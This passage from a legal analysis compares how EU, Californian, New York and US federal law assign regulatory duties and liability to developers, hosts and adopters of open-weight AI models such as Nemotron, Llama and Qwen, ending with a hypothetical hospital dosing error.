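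| EU Product Liability Directive | Supply in the course of a commercial activity | Probably the whole business | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The whole business, with affiliates | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar tests, after amendment | The whole business, with affiliates | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
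| US negligence law | Careless conduct and foreseeable harm | Neither price nor business | Existing state law |
| US product liability law | Commercial distribution of a defective product | Probably the whole business | Existing state law, with few rulings on AI |

### The EU exemption for open models

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to developers of general-purpose models whether or not they charge for them. Under the current text of *Article 53*, developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

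The first two duties don't apply to a model released under a free and open-source license if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The European Commission (2025) explained this exemption in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there for an exempt model.

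The exemption saves a developer some paperwork. The main loss for safety is the technical documentation, which has to cover how the developer tested the model and the results. The exemption has less effect on duties to test, because the AI Act does not require tests for weapons or hacking on ordinary models.

To qualify, a license must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. The Commission rules out licenses that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Llama's license fails because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. Muse Spark Open probably fails too, since its free commercial terms cover only some developers. The Commission allows restrictions that protect public safety if they are proportionate and don't single out particular users.

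### When a free model counts as monetized

A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model in certain ways. According to the Commission, these include charging for the model, requiring users to buy support, selling services the model needs to work, and hosting the model only on a site that charges users or shows them advertisements. Optional services don't count, even if they include premium versions of the model.

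The guidelines do not mention chips. The table shows how the test applies to the companies' practices, assuming the model meets the other conditions unless otherwise noted.

| Practice | Monetized? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia publishes Nemotron and sells chips | Probably not | Users can run the model without buying anything from Nvidia |
| Nvidia sells support for packaged models | Probably not | The subscription is optional |
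| Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and sells hosting | Probably not | Users can host Qwen themselves or go elsewhere |
| Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max only through its own paid service | Yes | Users have to pay for access; the weights are also private |
| Meta offers a model only in an app with advertisements | Yes | The app is the only way to use the model; the weights are also private |
| A developer collects personal data before allowing a download | Yes, unless it uses the data only for security | The Commission treats such data like payment |

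The last row could affect Meta, which has asked people for their name, date of birth and employer before they download Llama.

Nvidia and Meta both use free models to support another business, but the test is stricter for models funded by advertising because people see the advertisements while they use the model. By contrast, someone can run Nvidia's Nemotron on an AMD processor for years without paying Nvidia.

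A model that ran only on Nvidia's chips would be a harder case. The Commission wrote about paid services, and chips are goods, but users would still have to buy something from the developer to use the model. Training in four-bit numbers for Blackwell probably doesn't create that requirement, since a model that runs faster on one brand of chip still works on others.

The Commission's reading is also narrower than the text. Recital 103 of the AI Act denies the exemption to components monetized "through the provision of technical support or other services", and doesn't distinguish compulsory services from optional ones. Read literally, it could deny Nemotron the exemption, because Nvidia sells support for packages that contain Nemotron.

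The Commission's reading is more practical. Companies often fund open-source projects by selling optional support, and a literal reading would exclude many of these projects. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which makes the final decision. If the court prefers the literal reading, Nvidia will have to give regulators documentation it can now leave out, although it probably has most of this material already.

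### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. *Recital 104* states that an open license alone does not excuse their developers. Regardless of the model's price or their other business, these developers must evaluate the model, look for ways to attack it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

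The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning individual calculations. A common estimate of the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use at a time × training tokens

Tokens are pieces of text, often a little shorter than a word. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Many large open models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation counted toward the threshold.

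A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept the model's safeguards to support that argument. This rule is appropriate for open models because users can remove their safeguards.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum is based on the whole company's revenue, even where the developer's duties don't depend on the rest of its business. Nvidia's revenue in its October 2026 quarter equals about $463 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be nearly $14 billion at that rate. For Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, the maximum would be €15 million. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model, but a recall would have little effect on weights that have already been published.

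The law is weaker on people who modify models. Under the guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the change used more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computation, but it may change the risk more than months of ordinary training. The Commission admits that few modifications meet the one-third threshold today.

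A new ban better fits what developers of open models can do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since December 2, 2026, the ban has covered systems made for that purpose. It also covers other systems if such material is a foreseeable, repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. *Article 2*, in the artificialintelligenceact.eu edition, exempts many open-source systems from the AI Act, but not from its prohibitions. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures reasonable for how it released the system, including as open source. For example, a company that hosts an image generator could suspend accounts, while one that published the weights might have to release a safer version.

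### Product liability in the EU

Fines go to the authorities rather than to injured people. The main European law for compensating injured people is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't mention software. EU member states must put the new rules into national law by December 9, 2026.

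The directive covers only products placed on the EU market after that date. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August, so the old rules probably govern it, even if it hurts someone in 2028. Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, should be the first Nemotron model that the new rules clearly cover. But EU product law normally treats each unit separately, and nobody has settled whether a copy downloaded in 2027 is a new unit.

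The directive fairly clearly covers AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet. It is less certain whether it covers bare weights. The directive excludes information and "the mere source code of software", and a lawyer for Nvidia could argue that a file of numbers is only information. But the directive probably covers weights once someone builds them into a working system, because it defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that forms part of a product.

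#### Commercial activity

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". This matters more for a chip maker than anything in the AI Act's monetization test.

Several parts of the directive count against Nvidia. A company can supply a product commercially without charging for it, for example in a sponsoring campaign. Putting software on an open repository doesn't count as making it available on the market unless the developer does so as part of a commercial activity. Bryan Catanzaro's description of Nemotron as "a business decision" would be awkward for Nvidia in court, as would Jensen Huang's remark that more AI use means more sales of Nvidia computers.

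A court would probably find that Nvidia, Alibaba and Meta supply their models commercially, because the directive's exemption for open-source software was meant to protect research and volunteer projects. The directive names only two exchanges that make such software commercial, a price and the use of personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Nemotron requires neither, so Nvidia could argue that it is exempt, but the list doesn't appear to be complete.

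If so, Nemotron could be free under the AI Act and commercial under the directive without contradiction, because the two laws have different purposes. Openness can replace some of the documentation regulators would otherwise ask for, but it doesn't compensate people who are injured.

#### Which harms count

Individuals can claim for death, injury, recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used for work. They don't need to be customers. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, privacy breaches or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

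A job applicant would therefore have no claim under the directive if an employer profiled them with Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and then rejected them. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, mainly to the employer.

Liability for misuse is harder to predict. A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw. If an attacker hijacks an agent through an email and deletes a family's photographs, the family has a plausible claim against the agent's maker. Someone injured in an attack planned using a model would first have to prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The developer would argue that nobody expects a general-purpose tool to be safe in a criminal's hands, and might win.

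Once a victim shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology makes a defect or its effect too difficult to prove, the victim need only show that it is likely. The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense would be weak for a defect that a standard public test detects.

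#### Updates to published weights

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after they marketed the product. They lose this defense if the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and the product is still within their control. The directive defines control to include the ability to supply updates.

Nvidia can't change a model on a hospital's computers, but it can publish corrected weights. A court could therefore find that a downloaded Nemotron model is still within Nvidia's control. Such a ruling would give Nvidia a financial reason to correct its open models, which companies have rarely done. A developer is much better protected from liability if it publishes a correction and the user fails to install it.

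The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, but it makes a company liable for some of the harm that results from not providing them. It also removes one reason for companies to keep quiet about a fault, since a court cannot call an older version defective merely because a better one exists.

Under the directive, a modified product counts as within the original manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorized the modification, and an open-source license authorizes everyone to modify the model. Taken literally, this could make Nvidia responsible for changes made by thousands of strangers. For connections between products, however, the directive doesn't treat a manufacturer as consenting merely because it makes a connection technically possible or fails to prohibit it. Courts will probably avoid holding Nvidia responsible for all those changes, but they have no precedent for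 a license that gives everyone permission.

#### Harm outside the directive

For harms the directive doesn't cover, Europeans depend on national law, which usually requires them to prove that somebody was at fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

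### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold. The model in the earlier example, with 50 billion parameters in use, would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold.

Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

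The test counts a company's revenue from every source. If Nvidia and a start-up both gave away models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, Nvidia would need a safety framework because of its chip sales, while the start-up would not. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below the limit, so the company would have counted as a small developer in 2026 even if its models had crossed the computing threshold. The revenue test therefore covers chip makers, cloud companies and ad-funded companies more reliably than young companies that sell models.

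California can collect up to $1 million for each violation, regardless of the company's revenue. Nvidia earns that much in about 70 seconds, so for a company of its size, embarrassment probably matters more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. Companies have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Each repeat violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million.

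A threshold based on computing will miss some dangerous models. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned of this in its 2024 *Recommendations*. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of tests, so any fixed threshold will go out of date. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, and advised the government to watch for specific dangers. A company like Nvidia can release an excellent hacking model that falls below California's threshold, and the company's revenue will not bring that model under the law.

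Neither state law lets injured people sue for a breach of its safety rules. The voluntary White House accord doesn't give them that right either, so victims have to rely on older law.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

A person who sues for negligence, even over a free product, has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm. The developer's business may influence the case, because a jury that hears about Nvidia's profits may expect more testing from Nvidia than from a student who releases a model.

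Published safety rules can also become evidence against the company that wrote them. In its risk framework, Nvidia committed to scoring hazards and recording how it reduced them. If a release team skipped those steps, a lawyer could use the framework to argue that Nvidia knew what reasonable care required. Companies might respond to this risk by testing more or by promising less in public.

Product liability, which doesn't always require proof of carelessness, applies to commercial distributors of products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of state law that many courts follow, includes companies that supply a product without selling it in order to promote "some other commercial activity". This describes a chip maker's free model well. The main obstacle is that the *Restatement* mostly uses "product" for physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether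 software counts.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on AI as a product came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at age 14 in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

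Her ruling on Google matters more for companies that give models away. Google did not run the app. According to Garcia, its founders had developed the underlying technology as Google employees, and Google later supplied the company with cloud computing and specialized chips. Conway allowed two kinds of claim against Google:

- **Supplying a component.** Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product.
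- **Aiding and abetting.** Garcia argued that Google knew about the danger and still provided the computing that the app needed.

Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's account was true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 before a jury could test it. The ruling therefore shows that such claims can survive an early challenge, not that they would win.

Nvidia is usually further from the final product than Google was. It publishes Nemotron for everyone and may never learn that a particular business uses it. A victim would have to prove that the model itself was defective, unless Nvidia's engineers had helped build it into the product. Paid support could increase Nvidia's liability, because staff who help a customer adapt a model are helping to design the product and may learn about its dangers. The same applies to a cloud company that sends engineers to a customer.

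Victims of criminal misuse have a weaker claim. American courts often refuse to hold a supplier responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the supplier should have foreseen it. Proof that a company's testers had warned of that crime would help the victim. The company could avoid creating such proof by not testing, but a court might consider that careless too.

#### Pending bills

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025 by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. It would also stop developers from using contracts to escape that liability. Another Senate bill from the same year would instead limit developers' liability.

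Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors use their AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a description of how the model should behave, and update them within 30 days of discovering a new way the model fails. Protection would end if the developer acted recklessly. The bill would reward developers for telling users about faults, which is a good feature for open models. But a patient could have no claim against a developer that honestly documented a dangerous model.

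Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless they pass first. The newer Senate proposal for a duty of care could replace them.

### What the licenses change

Developers also try to limit their liability through licenses. The table covers the five main licenses for the models discussed here. All of them disclaim warranties and limit the damages the developer will pay.

| License | Models | Limits on use | Does the user promise to cover claims against the developer? |
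|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Open Model License | Many earlier Nemotron models | Rights end if the user weakens a guardrail without a suitable replacement | Yes |
| OpenMDW | Newer Nemotron models | None | No |
| Llama Community License | Llama 3 and 4 | Use policy; separate license above 700 million monthly users | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 | Many Qwen models, Gemma 4 | None | Only if the user offers a warranty or accepts liability of its own |
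| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 3 and earlier | Use policy that users must pass on | No general promise |

A license is an agreement between the developer and the user, so it generally can't take away the rights of a patient or bystander who never accepted it. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive bars companies from limiting an injured person's claim by contract.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims against someone else, and it can determine who ultimately pays. Suppose a patient wins $2 million from Meta because of a fault in Llama. Under the license, Meta could ask the business that used Llama to repay it. If the business can pay, Meta loses little or nothing and has little financial reason to prevent the fault. But a court might refuse to enforce the indemnity if the developer itself was to blame, and a small clinic might not have the money.

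Nvidia gave up this protection when it moved newer Nemotron models to OpenMDW, a short license from the Linux Foundation that covers weights, data and documentation. Users have to keep the license and notices of origin with any copies, and they lose their rights if they sue over patents or copyright in the model. Nvidia still disclaims warranties, but users no longer promise to pay its legal costs. Nvidia is therefore more likely to bear the loss itself if a court holds it liable.

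The change also removed the guardrail clause, which Nvidia had apparently already dropped from an intermediate license for some Nemotron 3 models. Under that clause, a company that switched off a safety filter without suitably replacing it lost the right to use the model. This gave honest businesses a legal reason to keep their filters, a decision that now depends on their own judgment and on other laws.

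Adopting OpenMDW gave Nvidia a clearer claim to the AI Act's exemption. The Commission expects anyone to be free to modify an exempt model, and a clause in Nvidia's old license restricted some modifications. Nvidia could have defended the clause as a proportionate safety measure, but under OpenMDW it doesn't need to. An exemption that rewards openness therefore gave Nvidia a small reason to drop a safety condition.

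### A hospital adapts a chip maker's model

Suppose Nvidia releases a free Nemotron model in 2027. A hospital downloads it, fine-tunes it on medical records and uses it to suggest drug doses. The model confuses two units and suggests ten times the right dose. A tired doctor approves the dose, and the patient's kidneys fail.

#### In the EU

The hospital is the easiest party to sue. The patient can sue it for poor medical care under national law, and probably also as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. The directive covers people who make a product for their own use and people who substantially modify one and put it into service. Turning a general chat model into a dosing assistant very likely qualifies. Treating patients without charge doesn't exempt a public hospital, since the directive covers products made for publicly funded services.

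The patient can sue Nvidia as the maker of a defective component. The outcome would depend on where the fault came from:

- If the original model already confused the units, Nvidia and the hospital could both be liable, and the patient could collect the full amount from either.
- If the hospital's fine-tuning caused the mistake, Nvidia could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose later or came from the hospital's design.
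- If Nvidia knew about the fault and never published a correction, it might be liable even though the hospital had the only running copy.

The hospital should therefore keep the original weights, test both versions, and record its instructions to the model. Otherwise, experts may be unable to tell which party caused the mistake.

Nvidia would probably point to its warranty disclaimer, but the patient never agreed to it and the directive overrides it. A warning not to use the model for medicine would help Nvidia more, because a product's intended use affects how much safety the public can expect. The warning still wouldn't be a complete defense if Nvidia could foresee that hospitals would use the model. Nvidia would have difficulty claiming it couldn't foresee this, because it advertises its technology to health care companies.

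Under the AI Act, the hospital would not take on Nvidia's duties as a model developer, because its fine-tuning would use far less than a third of the original computation. But the hospital would probably be the provider of a high-risk medical system. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists an exemption for open-source suppliers of such systems. That exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so Nvidia would need a written agreement with the hospital about the information and help Nvidia provides. It is unclear how such agreements would work for a model that thousands of strangers can download.

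The 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices until August 2, 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission has also proposed making Europe's medical device rules the main framework for these systems. The delay could affect the patient's case, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Until August 2028 the patient can't use the high-risk rules to establish this presumption, though existing medical device rules may support it.

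#### In the United States

The patient would probably sue the hospital and the doctor for malpractice. The doctor could blame the software, but doctors are supposed to notice a tenfold overdose. In California, defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

A claim against Nvidia would be harder than in Europe. The patient would have to either persuade the court that a model is a product or prove negligence. Nvidia would reply that it supplied a general component to an expert buyer that had changed the model and was responsible for checking it. That reply might succeed if Nvidia had only published the weights. It would be much weaker if Nvidia's staff had helped design the dosing assistant, or if the company had ignored reports that the model confused units.

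The pending RISE Act could make Nvidia immune if it had documented the model properly, whereas the AI LEAD Act, also pending, would give the patient a clear federal claim for defective design.

#### If a cloud company hosts the model

A cloud company's liability for a model it hosts depends partly on what it provides. If a hospital rents ordinary machines and installs Nemotron itself, the cloud company has supplied only computing power, so it is hard to blame for a wrong dose recommended by the model. If the cloud company offers Nemotron as a ready-made service, it chooses the version, the settings and perhaps the filters. If it sells a finished medical assistant under its own name, European law treats it as the manufacturer.

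| Defendant | EU | United States | Effect of a ready-made hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Probably liable as manufacturer, and for poor care | Probably liable for malpractice | It stays liable, but may recover money from the host |
| Nvidia | Liable if its model was defective | Possible, but harder to prove | Its basic position hardly changes |
| Cloud company | Usually not liable for renting ordinary machines | Usually not liable for renting ordinary machines | It may be liable if its version, settings or filters caused the harm |

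The directive covers cloud software, and an online service can count as a component if the product needs it to work. Suppose the cloud company retired one version of Nemotron and automatically moved the hospital to another, which read the hospital's units differently. The patient would have a good argument that the change caused the overdose. The company also couldn't easily claim that the defect arose after it supplied the service, because it could update the model at any time.

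In the United States, courts are less likely to apply product liability to a service, so the patient would mostly have to prove negligence. In Garcia's case against Google, the aiding and abetting claim survived because she alleged that Google knew about the danger. A cloud company that rents a model to thousands of hospitals and has received no complaints doesn't have that knowledge, but it may if other hospitals report the same mistake.

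The host may also have records of which version ran that day and when anyone changed it, though contracts and privacy rules often limit how much of each conversation it keeps. In Europe, a court can order the host to hand over relevant records if the patient sues it and has a plausible claim.
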